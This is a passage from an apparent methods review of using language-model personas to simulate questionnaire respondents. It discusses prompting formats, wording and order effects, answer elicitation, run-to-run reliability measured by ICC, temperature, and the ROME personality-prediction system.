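The prompt above presents all the items together. The alternative is a separate call for each item, with the persona repeated every time. The difference matters most for things the persona leaves open. Suppose half of the people who fit Joan's description love poetry, the other half can't stand it, and the questionnaire has two items about poetry. In a single call, the first answer is already part of the text when the model reaches the second:

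p(a₁, a₂ | persona) = p(a₁ | persona) × p(a₂ | persona, a₁)

In separate calls, the last term reduces to p(a₂ | persona). The model samples Joan's attitude to poetry again in each call, so half of the simulated Joans love poetry on one item and hate it on the other. Kumagae and Kaneko point out that separate calls pair answers at random among simulated people with the same description. Any correlation between items then has to come from differences between personas.

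Separate calls nevertheless remain the usual method. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* reviews 75 preprints, of which 66 used small separate calls and 17 used large ones, including eight that used both. Few explained their choice. The likely reasons for using separate calls are that Argyle and colleagues did so, that older models handled long prompts poorly, and that separate calls prevent one answer from influencing the next. Long prompts are much less of a problem now. The third reason still holds, although real respondents also remember their earlier answers.

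The paper then reports a test of both methods with GPT-5.4, which simulated each of 2,012 Singaporean respondents 30 times on 27 opinion questions. A full set of answers took about 20 seconds with small calls and 3 seconds with one large call, which also cut the total cost from $604 to $302. The single-call samples were at least as close to the human data. These results are a fairly strong argument for using a single call, though the questions concerned immigration and ethics rather than personality.

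Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė measured how much the answers change when the questionnaire is split up. Five models played 30 employees and answered the 68 items in three ways: all in one call, in three calls that kept each instrument mostly together, and in twelve calls with one subscale each. The table shows the average change in subscale scores relative to the single call.

| Model | Split by instrument | Split by subscale |
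|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.29 | 1.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

These figures are in standard deviations of the changes across personas, which is unusual. For each subscale, the researchers divided the average change by that standard deviation. A drop that averages 0.10 points with a standard deviation of 0.08 therefore counts as 1.25, even though 0.10 points is tiny. So the 1.26 for Llama 4 Maverick means that splitting changed its answers consistently, but not necessarily by much.

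Some of the smaller figures may be partly noise. Repeating identical calls for 100 personas gives an average of about 0.09 on this measure. With 30 personas that would be about 0.16, since such noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The figure for splitting by instrument was roughly twice that. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė plausibly conclude that splitting the questionnaire weakens the persona's consistency, but the comparison only measures distance from the single-call answers, which could be the less realistic ones.

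A middle course is to ask one question at a time but show the model some of its earlier answers as that person. Kumagae and Kaneko normally showed up to three, drawn at random, and in a further test they showed all of them. Over 100 questions, showing all of them puts a total of 4,950 earlier answers in the prompts, compared with 294 when showing up to three.

To judge the result, they measured how far real respondents were from their closest simulated match, as a ratio that is 1 if the simulation does as well as another human sample would. Showing the full history improved this ratio for all six models on both surveys. The gain was sometimes large, as with Llama 3.3 70B on American election questions (from 1.27 to 1.16), and sometimes negligible, as with Qwen3.5-9B on questions about values (from 1.27 to 1.26). None of the models did as well as a Gaussian copula. Besides its length, a drawback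 of the full history is that an odd early answer becomes a fact about the person that later answers have to fit.

### Order and wording

IPIP's advice that item order hardly matters is based on experience with people. Language models can be far more sensitive to presentation. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) reversed the answer scale for half of their simulated respondents. After they converted the answers back to the original direction, the two halves still differed by an average of about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. They used a small model, Phi-3-mini, and suspect that its size explains some of the effect, so a current large model may do better.

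They kept the mixture so that the two errors would cancel in the average, but the errors remain in each person's answers. If one order pushes answers up by 0.4 points and the other pushes them down by 0.4, mixing them adds 0.16 to the variance, which would raise a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.72. Simulated answers usually vary too little, so this increase would look like an improvement, even though it has nothing to do with the people. A researcher interested in individuals can put each item to each persona in both orders and average the two answers, which doubles the number of queries.

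The order of the items can also affect the answers. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) reports a pair of yes-or-no questions that always got two noes in one order but got two yeses 39% of the time in the other. Adding a persona changed some answers substantially but did not generally make answers less rigid. Kumagae and Kaneko gave each simulated respondent the questions in a different random order so that no single order could bias the whole sample.

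The wording around the items can also affect the scores. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) found that three equivalent ways of asking the same questions gave the same model significantly different personality scores. Those models answered as themselves, and a persona might be expected to make their scores more stable. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) tested this with three versions of a demographic persona prompt, which gave the same information but differed in layout, task instructions and opening words ("You are participating", "Imagine you are a person" and "You have been recruited").

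The score for reproducing human behaviour differed between wordings by 1.3 to 13.3 percentage points, depending on the model and the study. Switching between four designs for the simulated participants changed it by 3.2 to 24.4 points. At most, rewording changed the score three quarters as much as redesigning the participant did. A study that compares two kinds of persona using one wording for each could easily mistake the effect of the wording for that of the persona.

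A larger simulated sample does not solve this. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) describes the variation between equivalent wordings as systematic, meaning that a wording can push many simulated respondents in the same direction. If the researcher divides *n* simulated respondents evenly among *W* wordings, the variance of the sample average is roughly

σ²(wording) / *W* + σ²(respondents) / *n*.

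If wordings shift the average with a standard deviation of 0.2 and respondents differ with a standard deviation of 1, then 1,000 respondents give a standard error of 0.20 with one wording and 0.07 with ten. With one wording, even a million respondents would not reduce it below 0.20. Kumagae and Kaneko followed this logic by combining three instructions with three persona formats and assigning the combinations at random.

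Not every study finds such sensitivity. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) gave models half of each participant's answers and had them predict the rest. Results differed little between several versions of an instruction to be a consistent respondent. Telling the model to be an inconsistent respondent did change the results, and its answers then matched the real ones less often than chance. The consistent versions were very similar, so the small differences between them are unsurprising. The wording may also matter less when the persona already contains half of someone's answers.

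Even the labels can affect the answers. Lin cites a study in which models' moral judgements changed dramatically when "Case 1" became "(A)". A program called *QSTN* (2025) automates checks for such effects. It can shuffle or reverse the questions and options, switch the labels between letters and numbers, and remove the middle category or the "don't know" option. Lin also recommends keeping the exact prompts, raw replies, model version, settings and date, because without them nobody can tell later whether a surprising result came from the persona or from the label format.

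### Language and reasoning effort

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had their models answer for the same 30 employees in Lithuanian and in English. The average answer to an item differed by 0.26 points between the languages, compared with 0.05 points between two identical runs. The items kept much the same order from least to most endorsed, with a correlation of 0.89. But the average difference was 0.80 points for one version of Grok 4.1, and one item shifted by 2.1 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

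GPT-5.4 mini had the smallest gap between languages, at 0.13 points, but this may be because its answers vary little in general. On the item "I don't like changes", it answered 2 in 552 of 560 calls covering 28 different people. The comparison also can't show which language gives more realistic answers, because the real employees answered only in Lithuanian. The safest choice is the language in which the people to be simulated would fill in the questionnaire, because an English translation of a Lithuanian questionnaire is a different instrument even when humans answer it.

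Many current models can also reason at length before they answer. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared minimal and high reasoning effort in six models, measuring changes in the same unusual standard deviations as before. Only GPT-5.4 (0.37) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.31) changed clearly more than the 0.09 expected from repetition alone. High effort made three models more similar to the human sample and three less similar, with DeepSeek V4-Pro's similarity falling from 0.75 to 0.65. Since high effort costs 5 to 20 times as much with models that support it, they kept reasoning effort at the minimum.

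Kumagae and Kaneko's results are a little more favourable. Switching from no reasoning to low effort brought GPT-5.4 nano's simulated respondents closer to the real ones, especially on the election survey, where the ratio fell from 1.39 to 1.28. Further effort added little. Reasoning also left fewer simulated people with unusual combinations of answers. Perhaps a model that reasons about what a caretaker from Hull would say is more likely to give a typical caretaker's answers.

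A prompt can also request reasoning in the reply. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) presented a 120-item questionnaire in six blocks of 20 and reported that the answers improved when the model had to justify every choice. Amidei and colleagues instead requested a short explanation after all 24 answers. Since a model writes from beginning to end, an explanation placed there cannot affect the answers it explains, and it may not describe how the model arrived at them.

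### A number, its probability or a sentence

So far the model has replied with one number per item. If the software reports the probabilities of the possible next tokens, a single call can give the whole distribution of answers to an item. With the probabilities from the earlier temperature example (0.3 for "3", 0.6 for "4" and 0.1 for "5"), the expected answer is 0.3 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.8. This seems to take less computation and give a more precise result than drawing many answers.

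Methods based on token probabilities have done badly in practice. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) compared eight ways of obtaining fixed-choice answers, using ten openly available models and four datasets on political attitudes. It advises against them because their answers matched the human ones poorly. Its first recommendation is restricted generation, in which the software allows the model to produce only valid options. This prevents the reply that Joan would pick 4 or 5. It also prevents refusals, so a model with no basis for an answer still produces a normal-looking number.

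*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) shows another format, in which the model must return the exact text of an option, such as "Somewhat like me". This avoids confusion about which end of the scale a 5 is on.

Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* that asking for a number is itself the problem. The 90% figure mentioned earlier comes from this study of 57 personal-care surveys. When they asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash directly for a rating from 1 to 5, the models mostly answered 3, whereas real consumers mostly answered 4 or 5.

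In their alternative, Semantic Similarity Rating, the model first writes a sentence or two about how likely the persona is to buy the product. A separate embedding model converts this answer and five reference statements, one for each point on the scale, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The cosine similarity between the answer's list and each statement's list measures how close the two texts are in meaning, and each rating gets a probability proportional to its statement's similarity. If the similarities to the five statements are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20. The researchers averaged the results over six sets of reference statements so that the result didn't depend on a single phrasing.

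They also tried a simpler method, in which a second call to the same model reads the text and assigns a rating. They measured the similarity between the human and simulated distributions as 1 minus the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Number requested directly | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Text, rated by a second call | 0.72 | 0.59 |
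| Text, rated by similarity | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The improvement is large, but part of it probably comes from the conversion rather than the simulated consumers. In the example above, the reply is closest to the statement for a rating of 4, yet the conversion still gives a 10% probability to a rating of 1. It would spread out the ratings even if every consumer wrote the same sentence.

One of the researchers' checks gives some reason for caution. When they removed all demographic information from Gemini's prompts, the distribution matched the human one even better, at 0.91, but the simulated consumers became much worse at telling popular products from unpopular ones. The correlation with the human product averages fell from 92% to 50% of the maximum possible given the noise in the human data.

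Personality items would be a harder test for the similarity method. Maier and colleagues could use the same reference statements for every product because they asked the same question about each one. When they asked a different question, how relevant a product was, they had to write new reference statements, and on that question the second call ranked the products better than the similarity method did (91% against 82% of the attainable correlation). A personality questionnaire has dozens of different statements, many of them reverse-keyed. "I often keep in the background" and "I rarely keep in the background" differ by one word, and the method only works if the embedding model puts them at opposite ends of the scale.

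## Repeating the same question and measuring how much the answers vary

Suppose the model playing Joan answers "Keep in the background" with a 4. The software drew that number from a set of probabilities, so her description may have made 4 much more likely than any other answer, or several answers may have been almost equally likely. One answer isn't enough to tell which, but a researcher can find out by repeating the question with everything else unchanged.

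### Separating noise from differences between personas

The researcher fixes the persona, item, wording, settings and model version, then makes *m* separate calls, none of which may contain an answer from another. Software that stores replies to save money can hide the variation by returning the first reply every time, so Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave each call a fresh random seed.

Say five calls return 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3. Their mean is 4. The squared distances from the mean add up to 2, and dividing that sum by *m* − 1 = 4 gives a variance of 0.5. The standard error of the mean is √(0.5 / 5) = 0.32, which is roughly how far a mean of five calls tends to be from the mean of a very large number of calls. The standard error does not measure how far either mean is from a real caretaker's answer.

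Whether a variance of 0.5 is large depends on how much the personas differ. Suppose an invented auctioneer and an invented dentist also answer the item five times each, with means of 2 and 3 and the same variance of 0.5. The usual model for such data treats the answer of persona *p* in call *r* as a sum of three parts:

y(p, r) = μ + u(p) + e(p, r)

Here μ is the overall mean, u(p) is the persona's lasting difference from it, and e(p, r) is whatever was peculiar to that one call. The variance of u is the between-persona variance, and the variance of e is the run-to-run variance. Then

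ICC(1) = between-persona variance / (between-persona variance + run-to-run variance).

The three means (4, 2 and 3) have a variance of 1, but 0.5 / 5 = 0.1 of that is noise left after averaging five calls. The between-persona variance is therefore about 0.9, and ICC(1) is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64. An ICC(1) of 1 would mean that each persona gives the same answer on every call. An ICC(1) of 0 would mean that Joan's answers differ from the auctioneer's no more than they differ from each other.

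The model version is the hardest condition to keep fixed. Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, warn that the supplier can change the version behind a name like "gpt-5.4" without notice. Repeating questions can help detect such a change. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès found that two identical calls to GPT-5-mini gave the same answer 70.5% of the time. When they repeated questions from their main study with 1,000 of its personas about a week later, 69.9% of the answers matched the earlier ones. A much lower figure would have suggested that the model had changed.

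The same baseline is useful whenever a researcher changes the prompt. If removing a fact from the persona changes 30% of GPT-5-mini's answers, the fact may not have mattered, because 29.5% change even when the prompt stays the same.

### How many repeats to make

ICC(1) describes a single call. Averaging several calls cancels some of the noise, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average:

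ICC of an average of *m* calls = *m* × ICC(1) / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC(1))

With an ICC(1) of 0.825 and three calls, this is 2.475 / 2.65 = 0.93. The table gives the results for three starting values discussed below.

| ICC(1) of one call | Average of 3 | Average of 5 | Average of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 0.825 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 0.958 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first few repeats help most. If the model is already consistent, there is little left to gain after three.

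The value of 0.958 comes from Graham and colleagues, who had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officers of public companies and rate their optimism about the American economy from 0 to 100. They made three calls for each of 6,075 real survey responses. The standard deviation of the three ratings averaged only 2.2 points, and their mean had a reliability of 0.985. The design favoured consistency, though. If an officer had answered earlier surveys, the prompt included those answers, with an instruction to treat them as a strong guide. The responses also spanned 2002 to 2025, so the prompts described very different economies as well as different people.

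Some studies report the reliability of an average, which can make a fairly unreliable model look good. In *PTCBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for the stability of personality scores in language-model systems, GPT-4o-mini reached 0.91 for the average of several assessments but only 0.67 for a single assessment, which is the figure that matters to anyone who plans to run the questionnaire once. The benchmark uses a slightly different ICC, which ignores shifts that affect everyone equally in a given run.

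The number of repeats usually depends on cost. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) used five runs in its main experiments but three when it had many configurations to test. With one item per call, ten repeats soon become expensive, because 100 personas answering 30 items require 30,000 calls per model.

For a population average, it is better to spend the money on more personas if more are available. With *P* personas and *m* calls each, the variance of the overall average is

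between-persona variance / *P* + run-to-run variance / (*P* × *m*).

With 3,000 calls and an ICC(1) of 0.825, asking 1,000 personas three times each gives an average with 2.65 times the variance of asking 3,000 personas once each. This supports Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's choice to make only one call per persona in their main comparison. They then measured the noise in a separate panel. Repeats are more useful for predicting one person's answer, because the noise can't average out across people.

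Repeating a question to the same persona does not add respondents. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), a study of the cultural values that personas express, found an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.997 over 30 calls per persona, so it based its statistics on its 12 matched personas rather than the number of calls. With that ICC, treating the 12 × 30 = 360 answers as 360 respondents would make the standard error of an average too small by a factor of √(1 + 29 × 0.997), or about 5.5, and almost any difference would look statistically significant.

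### Three answers from each of 1,000 personas

Suchecki and Florès measured how much a model's answers to each question varied between runs and compared this with the variation among real people. They built 1,000 personas from real respondents to the European Social Survey in 28 countries, using 31 facts about each person, including 21 of their answers about personal values. GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions three times as each persona, giving 45,000 answers in total. Each answer came from a separate call at the model's fixed temperature of 1.

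ICC(1) averaged 0.825 over the 15 questions, so on average 17.5% of the variance was run-to-run noise. All three answers were identical in 57.9% of cases. Results differed a good deal between questions, as the table shows. The variances in the table are fractions of the variance of real people's answers to the same question.

| Question | Run-to-run variance | Total variance | ICC(1) | Pairs of calls with the same answer |
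|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for reducing climate change | 0.038 | 0.716 | 0.947 | 62.2% |
| How religious the person is | 0.046 | 0.656 | 0.930 | 51.9% |
| Country needs loyalty towards its leaders | 0.263 | 1.204 | 0.781 | 73.6% |
| Interest in politics | 0.045 | 0.128 | 0.645 | 92.1% |
| Mean of all 15 questions | 0.098 | 0.616 | 0.825 | 70.5% |

Interest in politics has the lowest ICC(1) of all 15 questions, even though GPT-5-mini repeated its answer to it more often than to any other, because the model gave almost every persona the same answer. In the main study, 88.6% of personas were "quite interested" in politics, compared with 33.2% of the real people. The personas therefore hardly differed, and the few answers that changed between calls accounted for over a third of the small total variance.

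In an invented example, 100 personas answer an item twice. Ninety answer 3 both times, four answer 2 both times, and six switch between 2 and 3. The two answers agree for 94% of personas, but ICC(1) is 0.54 because the between-persona variance (about 0.036) is only slightly larger than the run-to-run variance (0.030).

Religiosity is the opposite case. The answer changed in nearly half of the pairs, but the scale runs from 0 to 10, and moving from 7 to 8 matters little when other personas answer 1. So a low ICC(1) can mean that the answers are noisy or that the personas are too similar, and readers can tell which only by looking at the two variances separately. The difference matters especially to anyone who wants to give noisy items less weight, because interest in politics is the least reliable question by ICC(1), yet its run-to-run variance is about a sixth of that for loyalty towards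 leaders.

### Consistent models that are consistently wrong

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė repeated the questions more times with fewer people. They had 31 models fill in the 68-item work questionnaire 20 times for each of 30 employees, in a single call each time. ICC(1) ranged from 0.52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to 0.93 for several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a median of 0.87. These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.825 for GPT-5-mini because they are for scale scores, which average several items and so tend to be less noisy than single answers.

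Twenty-three of the 31 models matched or exceeded 0.78, a figure for human retest reliability that the researchers took from published studies. They conclude that most models are at least as reliable as a real respondent who fills in the questionnaire again. The numerical comparison is correct, but the human figure also reflects changes in people's lives and moods between the two occasions, and a simulated employee goes through no such changes between calls.

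Consistency also had little to do with realism in these data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one of the highest ICCs but the lowest similarity to the human sample of all 37 models in the main comparison (0.586 on the researchers' scale from 0 to 1). GPT-5.4 was equally consistent and scored 0.606. The large Qwen 3.5 model had an ICC of only 0.60 but the sixth-highest similarity, 0.777. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė call high reliability necessary but not sufficient, though their Qwen result suggests that a model may not need very high reliability to resemble a population.

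Any model can look stable when its personas are very different from each other. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) gave seven models descriptions of people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, or no description. The models filled in a 12-item symptom scale, scored from 0 to 36, with 50 runs per condition. The persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in scores. Another 6.8% came from variation between runs that the model and wording did not explain.

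But the low persona's average score was 1.2 and the high persona's was 29.0, and few real studies compare such extremes. If the averages had been a quarter as far apart, with everything else unchanged, the persona's share would have been about 43%.

The moderate persona varied most, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points, compared with 1.5 for the low persona and 2.6 for the high one. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues suggest that extreme descriptions leave less room for interpretation. The scale's lower limit probably contributes too, since a persona that averages 1.2 can hardly score lower. Part of the moderate persona's spread came from differences between models and prompt wordings, which the figure combines. The persona averaged 21.1 points when the prompt described its symptoms in words and 15.1 when the prompt rated them on a numerical scale, a difference that repeating only one of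 the prompts would not have revealed.

In longer conversations, stable answers also hid a decline in the symptoms a persona showed. Between the 6th and 18th turns of a neutral chat, the high-symptom persona's rating of its own symptoms rose by 0.2 points, while ratings by other language models, based on what it wrote, fell by 3.5 points.

In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) measured variation between repeats and variation between personas separately. Fifteen models played 100 personas and answered 30 items about moral values on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times each at a temperature of 0.1. For every persona and item, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the ten answers. Robustness is 1 divided by the average of these standard deviations. Susceptibility is the standard deviation of the personas'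 mean answers to an item, averaged over items.

Susceptibility varied little, from 0.66 to 1.04. Robustness ranged from 3.3 for DeepSeek V3 to 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the company behind a model explained nearly all the differences. Costa and colleagues take this as evidence that robustness depends mostly on the later stages of training, which differ between companies.

Dividing by a number close to zero exaggerates the 33-fold difference. Converted back to points, the average standard deviations were 0.009 for Claude and 0.31 for DeepSeek, both small on a scale from 0 to 5. Combining robustness with susceptibility gives a rough ICC(1) of nearly 1.00 for Claude and 0.84 for DeepSeek. Claude's answers clearly varied less, but DeepSeek's still depended much more on the persona than on chance.

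Training can also reduce variation without improving accuracy. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models further on essays by people with known Big Five profiles. They treated each trait as either high or low, which gives 32 possible profiles. The training reduced the variance of questionnaire answers by about 15% to 33%, but no model reproduced more than 3 of the 32 profiles on all five traits. Guessing would get 1 right on average.

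The model always gave its most likely answer, so this experiment did not test how much answers vary when a question is repeated. Because the researchers calculated the variance across the 32 profiles, some of the reduction may mean that the models distinguished less between different personalities. That would make a simulation worse, even though the lower variance looks like stability.

### Temperature zero

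Setting the temperature to zero seems an easy way to remove run-to-run noise, and both Petrov and colleagues and Wang and colleagues did so in the persona studies described earlier. The model then almost always returns its most likely answer, though the supplier's computers can still introduce small differences.

Temperature changes how much repeated answers vary, even when the model has the same information about the person. In the earlier example, the model gives "4" a probability of 0.6, "3" a probability of 0.3 and "5" a probability of 0.1. The variance of its repeated answers is zero at a temperature of 0, 0.19 at 0.5, 0.36 at 1 and 0.51 at 2. An ICC(1) is therefore hard to interpret without the temperature, and a value near 1 is expected at temperature zero.

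Costa and colleagues show this for five OpenAI models. They read the probabilities of the six possible answers and used them to calculate the variance at different temperatures, without repeating any call. The calculation agreed well with real repeats at temperatures of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. As the temperature approaches zero, their robustness score goes to infinity for every model. Where a supplier reveals the probabilities, measuring noise this way takes far fewer calls than asking ten times.

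A temperature of zero can also hide a near tie. Suppose a model gives Joan a 51% chance of loving poetry and answering 5, and a 49% chance of hating it and answering 1. At temperature zero she answers 5 every time, so her opinion looks perfectly reliable even though the opposite answer was almost as likely. Repeating the question at a higher temperature would reveal this uncertainty.

A model can give nearly the same answer every time and still be far from the real answers. Suchecki and Florès ran Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperature zero and left it out of the repeat experiment because they expected nearly identical answers. Its average answer to a question was still 0.44 human standard deviations away from the real average, and its answers correlated only 0.28 with those of the people behind the personas. GPT-5-mini, at a temperature of 1, did about as badly, with 0.50 and 0.26, though comparing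 two different models does not isolate the effect of temperature.

### Why a hundred Joans are not a hundred people

If the model's answers for Joan vary, the repeats may not represent different divorced caretakers from Hull, although real people with the same profile do differ. In the European data, the 31 facts in the persona predicted 19.2% of the variance in people's answers to a typical question. The remaining 80.8% includes the effects of everything about a person's history and outlook that the profile omits, as well as passing moods and careless answers.

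Repeating the same question produces much less variety than human answers show. GPT-5-mini's run-to-run variance was 0.098 on a scale where the variance of human answers is 1, or about 12% of the unexplained human variance of 0.808. Across questions, this percentage ranged from 4.5% for life satisfaction to 31.5% for loyalty towards leaders.

GPT-5-mini's answers vary too little from run to run even to imitate human inconsistency. Ahn and colleagues used data from 2,058 people who answered the same 49 items twice, about four weeks apart. After subtracting the average answer to each item, the correlation between the two occasions was 0.61, so about 39% of the variance in people's deviations from the average did not recur. If the same were true of the European questions, people's inconsistency would have about four times the variance of GPT-5-mini's run-to-run noise. This comparison is rough,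 because the surveys asked different things and some people really do change their minds in four weeks.

The same rough calculation suggests that stable differences between people with the same profile account for about 42% of the variance (the 61% that recurs minus the 19% that the profile predicts). The personas lack these differences, and repeated calls cannot supply them because the extra variation in one call does not persist in the next. Raising the temperature would increase this variation but not make it persist. In this experiment, the variation also did not carry over between questions, because each question was asked in a separate call.

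When a model answers the whole questionnaire in one call, each repeat might produce a slightly different but coherent Joan. The 20-repeat panel of Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used this format, and differences between repeats still made up only about 13% of the variance in scale scores for the median model. So even if the repeats did produce different Joans, those Joans had similar opinions about their work.

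## Using variation between repeated answers as a sign of noise

A model's answer to a questionnaire item may be more trustworthy if it stays the same each time the item is repeated. Lyu and Zhang built this idea into ROME, the system mentioned earlier that infers people's personality types from their social media posts. ROME does well at that task, but it is unclear whether using the variation between repeats helps.

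### From posts to a personality type

ROME predicts types from the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), which sorts people on four either-or dimensions: introversion or extraversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, and judging or perceiving. Someone who is introverted, sensing, thinking and perceiving is an ISTP. Lyu and Zhang used two collections of posts by people of known type, Kaggle (8,675 users) and Pandora (9,067), and trained on 60% of the users.

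First, GPT-4o receives a training user's posts and personality type, then answers a 60-item questionnaire as that user, on a scale from −3 to +3. It does this several times, and the researchers average the answers to each item.

A much smaller model then learns to predict the averaged answers from the posts and the wording of the items. It contains 32 small networks and mixes their outputs differently for each combination of user and item, because shyness and untidiness show up differently in posts.

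Finally, the small model learns to predict the user's type. It multiplies each predicted answer by a fixed weight for that item and combines the results with its own summary of the posts. For each dimension it uses only the items about that dimension, from 11 for sensing or intuition to 24 for thinking or feeling. Predicting a new user's type requires only their posts, because the small model predicts the questionnaire answers itself.

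### Calculating an item's weight

An item's weight depends on how steadily GPT-4o answers it and on how well the answers separate the types. Let *a*(*u*, *i*, *t*) be the answer to item *i* in the *t*-th attempt at playing user *u*. The averaged answer over *T* attempts is

ã(*u*, *i*) = (1 / *T*) × Σₜ *a*(*u*, *i*, *t*).

One item is "You are drawn to various forms of creative expression". For an ISTP user who had posted "I have zero desire to write anything", five attempts gave −3, −3, −2, −3 and −3. For another ISTP, who is always writing and making films, all five gave +3. The averages are −2.8 and +3, and the variances (dividing by *T* − 1 as before) are 0.2 and 0.

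ROME averages these variances over all *n* training users to get the item's mean variance:

*v*(*i*) = (1 / *n*) × Σᵤ Var[*a*(*u*, *i*, 1), …, *a*(*u*, *i*, *T*)]

With only the two ISTPs, *v* would be 0.1. Reliability is one minus the normalised variance:

reliability(*i*) = 1 − (*v*(*i*) − *v*min) / (*v*max − *v*min)

Here *v*min and *v*max are the smallest and largest mean variances among the items. This min–max scaling always gives the least variable item a reliability of 1 and the most variable item 0.

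For an item about introversion, importance starts from the difference between the average introvert and the average extravert:

*d*(*i*) = |mean of ã(*u*, *i*) over introverts − mean of ã(*u*, *i*) over extraverts|

The other dimensions work the same way. Min–max scaling converts *d* to an importance between 0 and 1, and then

weight(*i*) = importance(*i*) × reliability(*i*).

The table works through three invented items, assuming that *v* ranges from 0.05 to 0.85 across the questionnaire and *d* from 0.2 to 4.2.

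| Invented item | *v* | Reliability | *d* | Importance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties leave you full of energy | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| You answer the phone at once | 0.05 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| You would rather talk to a stranger than read | 0.85 | 0 | 4.2 | 1 | 0 |

The third item separates introverts from extraverts better than any other item in the questionnaire, but its weight is zero because its answers vary the most. This would happen however small the variances were. If they ranged from 0.0005 to 0.0085, for example, GPT-4o would hardly ever change an answer, but the item's weight would still be zero.

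Linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating two groups, weights each item by *d* / σ² if the items are independent within each group. Here σ² is the variance of the averaged answers within a group, which includes both real differences between users and the noise that remains after averaging. Suppose the real differences have a variance of 0.5 for every item and *T* is 5. For the third item, σ² is 0.5 + 0.85 / 5 = 0.67, so the weight is 4.2 / 0.67 = 6.3. The other two items get 5.8 and 2.4. The third item, which ROME discards, would count the most because averaging has already removed most of its noise.

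This rule does not apply exactly to ROME, because the small model uses its own predictions of the answers. Even so, giving the noisiest item zero weight is hard to justify statistically.

### How much the weights and the role-play help

Lyu and Zhang measured accuracy with Macro-F1. For each side of a dimension, F1 combines the share of predicted members who belong there with the share of actual members the system finds. Macro-F1 averages the two sides, so a system cannot do well by calling everyone an introvert. Averaged over the four dimensions, ROME scored 91.73 on Kaggle and 82.70 on Pandora, while the best other system in the main comparison scored 80.75 and 69.08.

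That comparison leaves out EERPD, a strong competitor that queries a language model about every new user. On Kaggle, EERPD scored 87.12 with GPT-3.5, and ROME scored about one point higher, 88.21, when GPT-3.5 did the role-playing. ROME was far ahead on Pandora. When Lyu and Zhang tested the Big Five on a collection of essays, ROME averaged 64.14 and EERPD 62.72.

To see which parts of ROME matter, they removed some of them and retrained the rest on Kaggle.

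| Version of ROME | Average Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 91.73 |
| Without item weights | 88.47 |
| GPT-4o sees the posts but not the type | 85.41 |
| GPT-4o sees the type but not the posts | 68.42 |
| Without questionnaire answers | 65.77 |

Removing the item weights lowered the average score by 3.26 points. About two thirds of the loss came from the judging/perceiving dimension, where the score fell from 81.32 to 72.55. The other three dimensions lost one or two points each. Lyu and Zhang attribute the loss to differences between items in both uncertainty and importance, but they removed the reliability and importance scores together. The importance score alone could account for the whole loss, and the reliability score might even do harm. Training one version with only the reliability score and another with only the importance score would settle this.

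It is a little surprising that fixed weights help, because the later layers of the small model could learn to scale each answer up or down themselves, and could undo any fixed weight except zero. Perhaps the weights just give training a better starting point.

In a further test, Lyu and Zhang kept the trained model fixed and removed one item per dimension. Removing the highest-weight item lowered the average to 89.39, with nearly all of the drop in the sensing/intuition dimension. Removing the lowest-weight item barely changed the average (91.71). They take this as evidence that the weights reflect how informative the items are. But ROME already multiplies the lowest-weight item by a number at or near zero, so removing it would make little difference even if the item were informative and ROME had wrongly ignored it.

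The evidence that role-play itself helps is better. Answers that GPT-4o produced from the posts alone raised the score by 19.64 points over having no questionnaire answers, while those it produced from the type alone raised it by 2.65. The useful answers therefore contain much more than the type label. The gain varies by dimension, though. On sensing or intuition, ROME already scored 92.35 without questionnaire answers, so role-play cannot explain most of its lead over earlier systems on that dimension.

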